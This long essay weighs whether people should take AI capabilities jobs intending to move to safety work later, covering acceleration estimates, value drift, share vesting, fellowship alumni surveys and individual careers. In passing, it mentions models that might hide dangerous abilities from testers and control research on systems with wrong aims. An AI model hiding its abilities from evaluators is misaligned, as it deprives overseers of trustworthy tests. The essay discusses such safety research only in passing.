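Now suppose the company has no fixed number of places and hires everyone who is good enough. Ben gets an offer whatever Ana does, so if she declines, nobody takes her place and the company loses all her work. 80,000 Hours thinks high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. A company like Anthropic, which grew more than fivefold in under two years, looks more like this second case.

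Even then, Ana's effect is smaller than her output. She runs experiments on chips that her colleagues would otherwise have used, and she takes up some of her manager's time. Once she is hired, the company is also slightly less short of engineers, so it may try a little less hard to recruit the next one. Her effect is somewhere between her full output and the difference between her output and her replacement's. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight.

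A job offer is some evidence that the company expects you to do the work better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. One critic of frontier companies wouldn't want a job where humanity's future depended on their not being too good at it. This is especially awkward for someone who plans to switch to safety later, because they need to do the job well to build career capital.

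Ngo makes a broader objection. He expects that the team behind ChatGPT told themselves someone else would launch such a product if they didn't. But the main people who might have done so also said they were motivated by safety, and were using the same excuse. Each could have been right about their own effect, while together they sped up AI a great deal. Ngo therefore suggests deciding as if you were choosing for many people, since others copy you or reason as you do.

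One forum user guessed that if the fifth of capabilities researchers most worried about AI all left the field, progress would slow by 5% to 10%. If AGI were ten years away, that would delay it by six months to a year. The user still opposed the idea, because the remaining researchers would have no worried colleagues to listen to when the danger became real. Carlsmith adds that some companies would race ahead whatever anyone else did, so a safety-minded company can't stop the race by setting an example. That is a reasonable argument against closing such a company, but a much weaker argument for an individual engineer to join it.

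### One author among 6,000

The survey's only number for one person's contribution to capabilities is Expert 8's estimate that one more researcher increases the number of NeurIPS authors by a six-thousandth. If progress depended only on the number of authors, one extra author working for ten years towards a goal ten years away would mean reaching it about 15 hours sooner.

That could easily be too low. Most of the 6,000 probably weren't working on anything that affects when AGI arrives. If only 500 people were, an extra one would bring it a week closer. Expert 9 adds that a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress in AI. Someone ten times as productive as the average person in that 500 would bring AGI more than two months closer. These estimates also leave out any effect on investors and rivals. One contributor on safety forums argued that people who worry about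 AGI speed up AI more than most researchers do, because they think for themselves about what comes next while others follow what is fashionable.

The 15-hour estimate could also be too high. Progress depends on chips as well as people, and each additional researcher probably adds less than the one before. If a fifth of researchers account for only 5% to 10% of progress, as the forum user guessed, each contributes a quarter to a half of an equal share, and the estimate falls to about four to eight hours.

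Even losing 15 hours of preparation may matter. Suppose that each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Losing 15 hours would then raise the risk by about 1 in 60,000. With eight billion people alive, that is more than 130,000 expected deaths.

By the same arithmetic, the good a person might do later looks just as large as the harm, as one forum user pointed out in reply to someone who had put a single doctoral student's effect on AGI's arrival at "about zero". Almost nobody will move safety research forward by months either. If tiny effects don't count, there is little reason to plan a career in safety, and if they do, the harm counts too. By headcount, one more person does add a larger share to safety than to capabilities, about 1 in 1,100 on the 2025 estimate. That comparison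 favours Expert 8's conclusion, but it assumes that a year of work is equally effective in both fields, which nobody has shown.

### When safety research speeds up AI

The plan to switch later assumes that the harm stops when a person moves to safety work. Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that safety researchers did much to advance capabilities over the past decade, so the distinction between safety and capabilities research has become mostly meaningless.

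A team at OpenAI built WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. As Ngo remembers it, John Schulman, who worked on the project, argued that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers joined because they cared about safety. OpenAI then built ChatGPT largely on that work, and a member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that the team presented as a way to improve alignment. Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later Gemini models. In its first paper, Anthropic described building a general assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic was creating the predecessor of its commercial product, Claude, in order to have something to align.

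Ngo blames particular people, but also researchers' habit of justifying projects by what they expected to change "on the margin". There are so many ways to imagine the future that a clever person can find one in which almost any project helps. Safety researchers also rarely criticised powerful people, so nobody challenged the weaker excuses. Ngo says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI himself. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he doesn't think people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should have great power.

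Some of the people involved disagree. Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human feedback at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed in a reply to Ngo that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable in many of these cases. But he thinks almost any progress on alignment will do this, and that Ngo ignores the benefits. He notes that today's models could cause much more havoc than they do, and that they mostly write out their reasoning in language people can read. Ngo answered that most of what has gone better than expected was luck.

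Ngo saw some of these events, but he relies partly on memory and on guesses about other people's motives, and he has withdrawn one claim about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Marks defends work that he is paid to do. Their exchange can't settle whether the research did more good than harm, but it does show that many well-informed people who wanted to make AI safer helped build the products that sped up its development.

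*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to an earlier post by Ngo, quotes a list of mistakes that Ngo thinks the field is still making. One is building AI systems to do alignment research, which requires nearly the same abilities as capabilities research. An engineer who leaves a product team to work on such systems may therefore speed up AI more after the switch than before.

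### Is it wrong even if it changes nothing?

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, once used replaceability to defend lucrative careers that do some harm, provided people give away much of what they earn. A post on the ethics blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre criticised him for mentioning that speculating on wheat can do harm but not treating that harm as a reason to choose another job. It quoted someone with decades of experience on Wall Street, who said the people who packaged mortgages for investors before the financial crisis could not have undone the damage even by donating everything they had ever earned.

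Many people also think that causing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good. A post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2013) applies this to careers, using a bombing raid as an example. It doesn't seem right to cause the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others, even if nobody intends the deaths. By the same reasoning, doing slightly more good than harm wouldn't justify taking a capabilities job.

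MacAskill's later position is more cautious. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which he co-wrote, tells people to avoid seriously harmful work in the vast majority of cases, even if they expect to do more good overall. It argues that even if someone else would otherwise do the job, the work may violate other people's rights, damage the worker's character, or make it more acceptable for others to take similar jobs. People also tend to overestimate the benefits, especially when they stand to gain money or status, and there is often a similar but harmless job that is almost as good.

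The article allows exceptions. Based on a rough impression of the philosophical literature, it says that many people would accept a serious harm if the benefits were 100 times larger, and that others would require anything from 10 to more than 1,000 times. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times larger may be enough. But when the benefits are less than 100 times the harm, the article says it is probably best not to go ahead unless the people who lose out have consented.

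The 80,000 Hours article doesn't apply this test to AI, and the answer would depend on which part of the test a person stresses. Any harm from a capabilities job is a side effect, which favours taking the job. But the risk falls on everyone alive, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. The benefits also depend on a later move to safety work, which may never happen. Someone who takes consent seriously would therefore need to expect far more good than harm before taking the job.

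In its guide to frontier companies, 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if the work would happen either way. It is wary of arguments for doing harm as part of a plan to do more good, because they are easy to abuse. But it thinks ruling out such plans entirely would be too dogmatic, since many actions carry some risk. It advises anyone in this position to think carefully and talk to others.

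Carlsmith also distinguishes whether a job does good overall from whether it is permissible to take. His intuition is that some people he knows are right to work even at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to do more harm than good. But he is thinking of people who focus on safety, so his view gives little support to someone who would spend three years making models more powerful before switching to safety.

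### The view that faster progress is good

Some people reject the acceleration argument because they want AI to arrive sooner. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that helps AI developers automate human work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they respond to critics who say their work will destroy the world, and complain that these critics have no standard argument to answer. Barnett has argued that faster progress will bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and that nobody can predict long-term harms big enough to outweigh them. He also doubts that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves once they can write software.

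Delaying advanced AI would also do harm if it can cure diseases. Roughly 100,000 people die every 15 hours, and some of them might have lived if better treatments had come 15 hours sooner. Carlsmith replies that even people who care only about the near future would probably do better to wait at least a few years for superintelligence, because they would be more likely to survive it. Whether he is right depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is and how much extra time would reduce the risk.

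Others defend speed on safety grounds. One person told Ngo that greater capabilities may be the most likely path to safety, since nobody can uninvent the technology. Someone else called this argument "accounting fraud", because it credits people with the good effects of their work and assumes the bad effects would have happened anyway.

If Barnett is right, a capabilities job does no harm by speeding up AI, and people can choose it for the same reasons as any other job. They also have much less reason to plan to switch to safety work later.

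## Why might someone who means to switch never do it?

Someone who takes a capabilities job planning to move to safety work has to act on that plan years later, with different friends, a higher income and perhaps different beliefs. Colleagues may convince them that the danger is smaller than they thought, or they may convince themselves. They may keep their beliefs but put off the move to get a promotion or wait for shares to vest. The job may also change after they start, or no safety organisation may hire them.

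Value drift explains only some failures to switch, and the different causes look the same from the outside because the person is still in the capabilities job. Telling them apart requires knowing what the person believes, which jobs they have applied for and what they would lose by leaving. Nobody seems to have collected this information for a group of people over time. The evidence is mostly testimony, along with some experiments on conflicts of interest in other professions.

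### Colleagues' opinions

Expert 4's main advice in the 80,000 Hours survey is not to underestimate value drift. They wouldn't be surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn machine learning, made friends with AI researchers, came to admire the systems they were building, and ended up agreeing that AI risk is overblown. The person never hears an argument for that view that would have convinced them at the start. Expert 4 thinks this is likely but doesn't mention a real case.

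Expert 1 thinks, from experience, that people at companies that do capabilities work tend to have, or to develop, the belief that making AI safe will be fairly easy. Expert 1 guesses that much of this comes from motivated reasoning and pressure to conform. But optimists may also be more likely to apply, and worried staff more likely to resign, so a company could grow more optimistic without anyone in it changing their mind.

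To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask people what they believe before they join and ask them again a few years later. If colleagues were responsible, newcomers' views would move towards their team's. The views of two similar graduates, one on a worried team and one on a relaxed team, would diverge even though both could read the same published research.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for AGI, left in October 2024 partly to become more independent. He said it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. Brundage did policy work and remained worried about AI, so his account shows that someone can feel pressure to favour their employer without giving in to it.

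In its 2024 guide to frontier companies, 80,000 Hours thought a complete reversal was unlikely because its impression was that staff at the leading companies were at least somewhat concerned about the risks. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. If employees now see less of their old allies in the movement, they will also hear fewer objections from people they like.

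### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means judging arguments partly by whether their conclusions suit you, usually without noticing. A capabilities engineer has a motive to decide that the danger of AI is exaggerated, because deciding that AI is very dangerous would mean resigning or living with an uncomfortable thought.

The best evidence on how a job can do this comes from research on auditors, who check the accounts of the companies that pay them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time on average, compared with 21% for the others. The difference was modest,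 but it appeared even though the answers had no real consequences and the consent form had told everyone that the study was about auditor independence and bias.

A second experiment tested whether people knew they were biased. The researchers put 112 volunteers, mostly young adults, into groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company, each advised by an agent, and all four read the same information. Afterwards the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth, and earned extra money if they came close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimate by about $130,000, but they were $4.2 million below the experts.

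Some agents got a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could win further business from the client. These pay schemes made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. In a third experiment, every agent got a fixed fee and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. Agents who had never met their clients were perhaps a little less biased than the rest, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

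Acting for one side for about an hour was enough to bias people's private judgement, even when they were paid to be accurate. The result about pay doesn't carry over well to AI companies. With only 56 agents spread over two sides and three schemes, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and a few dollars is far less than a fortune in shares. The experiments also measured opinions about the price of a company, and an engineer's worry about catastrophe may be harder to change.

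Motivated reasoning would probably affect an engineer's views on some topics more than others. They might stay open-minded about when AGI will arrive, which has little bearing on whether their job is acceptable, while growing steadily surer that their employer will handle AGI well. They would also look much harder for flaws in worrying papers than in reassuring ones.

### Promotion and status

Expert 1 also warns about people who find a capabilities role comfortable, keep getting promoted and never get around to the most important safety work. Such a person may still be as worried about AI as they were on their first day. They might plan to leave after two years, then put it off because they are about to lead a team, and again because the team has a model to launch.

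Moving to safety can also mean taking a more junior role. Someone who runs a pretraining team of twenty may have to become an ordinary researcher, because they have never chosen a safety research question of their own. They also give up a prestigious job. Ngo says prestige helped draw him to OpenAI, and it could keep others there too.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) suggests why this kind of delay can become harder to end. It describes a gradual process it calls moral seduction. In its example, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year, the auditor is helping with a cover-up. The paper also points out that doing the right thing often brings an immediate and certain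 loss of income and standing, while the penalty for carrying on is uncertain and distant. People tend to risk the later penalty rather than accept the certain loss.

This was a theory built on earlier research, and the account of the auditor's four years was a hypothesis. Nelson wanted more data before anyone reformed auditing. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier. The comparison is also limited because an engineer who postpones a career change isn't covering up fraud. But each delay does make the next one easier to justify, since leaving in year four raises the question of why they didn't leave in year two.

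The sign of this mechanism is that the person keeps postponing their departure without changing their opinions. They would still say AI is dangerous, but they wouldn't have applied for a safety job in the past year, or they would have turned one down.

### A role that changes after hiring

People can also end up doing different work from what they signed up for, or see their work used for something else, as the safety-minded researchers on WebGPT did. An engineer who takes a job because the manager promised a day a week with the safety team may lose that day when a rival releases a better model.

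The safety team that someone plans to join may not last until they're ready to switch. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned less than a year later and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He also criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. OpenAI broke up the team when Leike left, so an engineer who had been preparing to transfer to it could no longer do so.

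A role can also shift towards safety projects, and Expert 1 expects that a reasonable share of people in capabilities roles can make this happen if they ask. If a changing role is what keeps someone from safety work, the change should show in how they spend their time. It should also affect several people on the same team at once, usually after a reorganisation or a product launch.

### Golden handcuffs

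Frontier companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest, meaning employees receive them gradually. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of Anthropic's staff share awards vest over four years of service. Commonly, a quarter of the shares vest after the first year and the rest vest in equal monthly parts over the next three years. Anthropic's finance chief received stock options on this schedule when he joined in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

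Suppose an engineer joins with a grant of shares worth $1.2 million, and the share price stays the same. If she leaves after 11 months, she gets none of them. After a year she gets $300,000 worth, and then another $25,000 worth each month. If she leaves after two years, she keeps $600,000 worth and gives up the other $600,000.

Many technology companies also top up these grants to keep people from leaving. Suppose she gets another $400,000 in shares on each anniversary, vesting monthly over the following four years. The table shows what she would give up by resigning just after each anniversary.

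| Years worked | Unvested shares from the first grant | Unvested shares from top-ups | Total given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900,000 | $400,000 | $1.3 million |
| 2 | $600,000 | $700,000 | $1.3 million |
| 3 | $300,000 | $900,000 | $1.2 million |
| 4 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Suppose an employee's first share grant finishes vesting after four years. If she has received newer grants in the meantime, leaving then could cost her almost as much in unvested shares as leaving after one year. Someone who plans to go "once my shares have vested" may therefore always have another batch to wait for.

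These figures overstate her loss in one way, because she would have to work for the unvested shares, and another employer would pay her for the same time. If a rival offered a similar package, leaving would cost her very little. A nonprofit or a government usually can't match that package, so people moving to safety work outside the companies lose the most.

A rising share price greatly increases how much an employee gives up by leaving. Anthropic's shares were worth $17.66 at the end of 2025, and the company sold shares at $83 in its November 2026 listing. If the engineer had received her first grant at the lower price, the half she would give up by leaving after two years would be worth about $2.8 million at the listing price. A rival hiring her now would set her new grant at current prices, so even another frontier company might struggle to match what she would earn by staying.

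When companies fear losing a particular employee, they also offer that person more money to stay. Nolan's 2025 article reports that OpenAI offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra shares, to stop them joining a start-up founded by its former chief scientist. Few people who start in a junior role will get such an offer.

Some people do leave despite the money. The same article cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80% of the staff it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. But many people who leave one frontier company go to another, and OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Retention figures are therefore little help in estimating how many people move to safety work.

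If money keeps people in place, resignations should cluster just after large blocks of stock vest or employees get a chance to sell shares. Among people with similar views and jobs, those with the most unvested shares should also stay the longest.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Until then, most staff share awards depended on both length of service and a second condition that only the listing could meet, so an employee could work for four years and still be waiting for the shares. Employees who have served the required time now own shares they can sell.

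*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) estimates that the average employee would have more than $40 million, and that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. These are estimates because the company's filing doesn't list what individual employees own. The average is also misleading, because a few hundred very rich people pull it up. More than four-fifths of the staff at the end of September had joined in the previous 21 months, so most employees had vested less than half of their first grant.

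Anthropic staff can't sell all their shares at once. They could sell 10% on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most will have to set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many will then have to wait 60 days before it goes through. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report on KSL, says many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

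The listing probably makes it easier for early employees to leave. Someone with $10 million in the bank can take a nonprofit salary, or work on safety for years without any salary. But the listing probably makes staying more attractive to recent hires, who are much more numerous. For someone hired in 2025, unvested shares have multiplied in value and now have a public price. For people thinking of joining now, grants start from a high price and may never grow much.

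Wealth can also be an unselfish reason to stay. An employee who means to give most of their money away can tell themselves that one more year of vesting will pay several safety researchers' salaries. That may well be true, but it would be just as true the following year, so they could justify staying indefinitely. Even after leaving, employees who keep their shares have a financial interest in believing that the company is good.

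Other companies have let staff sell shares without a listing. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares held by each current or former employee who had worked there for at least two years, to a maximum of $2 million per person. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) says that comparable arrangements at OpenAI have been larger. Such sales can also give people the money to leave. But a private company decides who may sell and when, so former staff depend on its goodwill until it lists and they can sell to anyone.

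Anthropic's chief executive has reportedly worried that so much money could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* says that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Their answers are weak evidence of commitment, because candidates don't own any shares yet. Resignations over the first half of 2027 will be better evidence, if someone also finds out where people go. If many leave for safety organisations, that would suggest money had kept them from moving sooner. Many early retirements would instead suggest that a lot of employees had no strong wish to do safety work.

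### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements with departing staff also barred them from criticising the company or saying that the agreements existed. OpenAI dropped these terms after a public outcry.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take vested shares from anyone, so he kept them. His case shows that some people are willing to give up a great deal of money to act on their beliefs. It also suggests that the pressure on everyone else was strong, since most people wouldn't risk their family's savings for the right to criticise a former employer.

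The agreements probably didn't stop many people from changing jobs, since staff could sign and then go to work on safety. But they made it harder to do safety work that involves criticising OpenAI, such as journalism, campaigning or independent evaluation. They also meant that anyone deciding before May 2024 whether to join OpenAI heard much less from people who had left unhappy than from people who liked it. 80,000 Hours thinks a frontier company could still pressure former employees in other ways.

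### No safety job to go to

Some people try to switch and fail, because safety jobs are scarce enough that a capable engineer can apply for a year without success. Their aims haven't changed. They will have a record of rejected applications, whereas someone held back by comfort or money will have made few applications or declined some offers.

Contracts can also be an obstacle. According to Nolan's 2025 article, Google DeepMind reportedly bars some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months, while still paying them. That could delay a move to Anthropic's safety team, though it may not affect a move to a university or a nonprofit.

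Rejection may also lead to drift. Someone who has been turned down eight times can take comfort in deciding that safety research doesn't achieve much anyway. If they applied before the doubts began, the lack of jobs probably ended the plan, whatever reason they now give. Unlike the other mechanisms, this is one that employers could largely fix by hiring more people.

### Drift or learning?

Some people who stay in capabilities work will have changed their minds for good reasons. 80,000 Hours accepts that colleagues may improve someone's beliefs with good arguments. Someone who joined because they thought AI was very dangerous, then learned it was less dangerous than they had thought, would be right to reconsider the plan.

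People inside frontier companies know things that outsiders don't, such as which safety methods work on unreleased models and how managers behave when a test goes badly. So when an engineer and an outside critic disagree, the cause might be their knowledge, their roles or both. In the experiment with buyers and sellers, everyone had read the same information, so a difference in their opinions could only come from their roles. The experimenters could also compare everyone's opinions with those of a panel of experts, but nobody can look up the true risk from AI.

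But people with inside knowledge reach different conclusions. Kokotajlo and Leike worked at OpenAI and left more worried about how it was handling the risks, while other well-informed people stayed. Much of what employees learn is about how current models behave, which is only limited evidence about whether much more capable systems will be safe or whether governments will act in time. Outsiders often can't check an insider's reasons, because the evidence is confidential.

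Expert 4's story suggests a useful test for people whose views have changed on the job, which is whether they can name the argument that changed their mind and whether they would have accepted it before taking the job. One engineer might say that she expected models to hide dangerous abilities from testers, but she spent a year running such tests and they caught the problem far more often than she had predicted. That reason would have interested her before she took the job. Another engineer might say that he has worked with his colleagues for three years and they are clearly sensible, but he already knew before he joined that AI companies employed sensible people.

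Suppose someone started capabilities work believing that AI had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and now thinks it is 5%. That is a large change, but a 5% chance is still an excellent reason to do safety work. If they have completely dropped the plan to switch, something other than the new estimate probably contributed to that decision.

To judge why someone changed their mind, an outsider can ask them to explain their old view. A person who has learned something can usually explain the case for worrying about AI in a way that worried people recognise, and can say which part turned out to be wrong. It is a bad sign if they remember only a caricature of it. Timing is also useful evidence. A change of mind soon after a surprising research result is easier to trust than one soon after a large grant of shares, though one person's timing could be a coincidence.

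With a larger group, researchers could test whether insiders are better informed by asking staff and outside critics to predict things that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether a new model will pass a certain safety test. If the insiders were more accurate, they would deserve more trust on the larger questions too. Researchers could also ask former staff who have sold their shares and made new friends how worried they are now. If their old worries had returned without any new evidence, their earlier optimism was probably drift.

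The same questions apply to people who do safety work. They also have friends who agree with each other, and their salaries depend on the danger being real. Someone who leaves a capabilities job for a safety organisation and becomes much more worried within six months should also ask which argument made them more worried.

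## How many people who start in capabilities later move to safety?

Nobody knows how many people carry out the plan to switch later. Agrippa wanted this number in 2022, but no study appears to have followed people from the start of their capabilities jobs to see who moved to safety work.

The only evidence of people moving from capabilities to safety is individual careers, mostly described by journalists or by the people themselves. The closest data come from safety fellowships that have checked what their former fellows do. Most of the fellows they know about work on safety, and estimates of the share who went into capabilities range from about 1% to 11%. But these people entered the field through safety, so the figures measure movement from safety to capabilities, not the reverse.

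### What fellowships know about their former fellows

Fellowships have a reason to track where their alumni work, because critics accuse them of training staff for the AI industry. In 2023 MATS said that programmes like its own might encourage people who end up furthering capabilities, and called this a real and important concern.

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Of those surveyed, 72 people (46%) replied. Among them, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are wrong). Another 29% were doing independent alignment research, bringing the total to 78%. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

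MATS first published that last figure, the share working in capabilities, as 7%, counting five people. It then noticed that two of the five hadn't finished the programme in the period the survey covered, and that two more had replied only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Excluding all four gives 1%, while adding back the two late respondents gives 3 out of 74, or about 4%. Respondents could also tick more than one kind of work, and some on safety teams at frontier companies ticked both alignment and capabilities.

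The people who didn't reply matter much more. The response rate was 46%, so MATS heard nothing from 85 of its roughly 157 alumni. People who have left safety have less reason to answer a safety fellowship's questionnaire, and may find it awkward. The true share in capabilities would be about 11% if a fifth of the 85 had gone into it, and under 1% if none had. The 56 people in alignment work were 78% of respondents but only 36% of all alumni.

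MATS staff said they were also looking up where each former fellow worked. One of them has since said that, in the fellowship's long-term career data, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. That would put capabilities at 11% of the two groups combined, far above the survey's figure. The staff member didn't give definitions or a breakdown by year, so the higher figure may reflect newer fellows or a different way of sorting jobs. It would also be consistent with people who leave safety tending not to answer surveys.

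MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. MATS had about 446 alumni by January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, so perhaps a quarter of them answered. MATS warns that the respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. Nearly a third of the 106 replies in its analysis came from the two newest cohorts, who had had little time to leave the field.

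This second survey can't show what share of respondents went into capabilities work, because the analysis doesn't distinguish fellows who do safety work at a frontier company, such as those on Anthropic's alignment team, from fellows who do capabilities work there. Across all cohorts, about 101 of the 106 respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and about 86 at a frontier company, so the two groups must overlap heavily. MATS's own summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, from 50% to somewhat over 80%.

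Christopher Clay, a participant in a summer research programme, avoided the problem of non-response by looking people up. His dataset covered 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and the governance fellowship GovAI. He estimated that 4.5% of them, about 30, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

Clay calls his results directional. He used AI tools to extract the data, had no formal definition of safety work, and says he was "eyeballing it". His 4.5% could overstate capabilities work, since frontier companies also employ security and policy staff who may be reducing risk from outside the safety team, or understate it, since it leaves out capabilities jobs at smaller companies. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship and had little chance to leave the field. Clay hadn't sorted the 30 by company or role when a reader asked about them, but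 he offered to look again.

MATS followed up with fellows who had stayed on for its spring 2024 extension, within five months of their finishing. It found that 61% were working on safety full time and 6% were building skills in industry jobs outside safety. The 6% were doing something close to the plan to switch later, but it was too early to see whether any of them would return to safety work.

### Why these figures answer a different question

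MATS picks applicants who want to work on safety and then helps them into the field. A graduate who joins a pretraining team gets no such help, even if they care about safety just as much. So the fact that a fellowship keeps 90% of its people in safety is very weak evidence of the graduate's chances of moving there later.

Few MATS fellows have had time for much of a career in capabilities. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow is 27 and that a fifth have no bachelor's degree. Some do come from industry, including one respondent to the 2024 survey who had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying. MATS asks applicants about their experience, so it could count how many fellows came from capabilities jobs and how many of those stayed in safety, but that count would cover only people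 who had already decided to move and had won a place.

The same problem affects a larger survey by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety work. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that in 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. A quarter named a university group among their top four influences, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. But Coefficient Giving chose people who were already doing work it considered valuable, or who seemed likely to, so people who had planned to do such work but went into something else were unlikely to be asked.

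A survey of safety workers could show how many of them once had capabilities jobs, but this is easily confused with the share of people in capabilities jobs who later move to safety. Suppose 300 of today's safety workers started in capabilities intending to switch. The survey would count the same 300 whether 600 or 6,000 people had started with that plan, although half would have succeeded in the first case and one in twenty in the second.

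Loose definitions of safety work make all these figures harder to interpret. Most of the data depend on how people describe their own work or where they work. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes a habit of treating research as relevant to safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. It adds that researchers have an incentive to present capabilities advances as safety work when they apply for grants. A fellow who trains better reward models at a frontier company could honestly report working on alignment while spending most of the year making a product more useful.

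The staff turnover figures Nolan reported don't help either, because they show who changed employers, not who changed the kind of work they do.

### What publication records could add

Researchers' published papers could show career moves that no survey covers. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) uses papers to track computer scientists' moves between AI, systems and theory. For each year in which an author publishes, it labels them with the field where they have the most papers that year. It counts a move when the label differs from the one for the previous year in which they published.

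The same method would work for capabilities and safety if someone first sorted the papers, but the count of people flowing into a field would have to exclude newcomers whose first papers are in it. The study counts them along with people who moved from elsewhere. Safety has grown quickly by attracting new graduates, so including them would make switching look much more common than it is.

People who stop publishing are a bigger problem. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) followed researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to see whether they had started publishing elsewhere. It found 5,403 established authors from 2015 to 2020, then dropped everyone with no paper on the subject since 2021, which left 4,181. That makes sense for a study of where active researchers publish, but in a study of capabilities careers it would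 remove many of the people who matter most. Frontier companies keep much of their work secret, so someone who joins one and stays may never publish again, while someone who moves to a safety nonprofit probably will. Dropping people who stopped publishing would therefore make the switching rate look too high.

The closest study is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It compares AI safety with AI ethics and finds that researchers in the two fields mostly work separately and depend on a handful of people to connect them. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of safety and capabilities. Such a study would miss engineers and business staff, who rarely write papers, and it couldn't show who had planned to switch.

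### Nick Joseph's two switches

Nick Joseph's career is the best-documented example of the plan to switch later, and shows how the plan can reverse. He described his career to 80,000 Hours in May 2024, when he led pretraining at Anthropic.

He had planned to get a PhD in economics and work on global poverty. During an internship at GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most effective charities, several people told him he should worry about superintelligent AI. He left thinking they were crazy, but he kept arguing with people who held this view and feeling that he had lost. After a few years he was convinced enough to go into AI, partly because the economics route had turned out to be longer and less promising than he'd expected.

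Joseph took a job at Vicarious, a company that set out to build AGI but had shifted towards robotics. He worked on computer vision and learned to do machine-learning research. He was fairly happy to keep learning before moving to safety, until 80,000 Hours contacted him and urged him to move sooner.

He applied to OpenAI's safety team, which he thought was producing by far the best safety research. OpenAI rejected him twice. Vicarious let him spend half his time reading safety papers. He also tried some research of his own but didn't really know where to start, and he summarized papers for an alignment newsletter, partly to keep himself motivated. OpenAI hired him on his third application.

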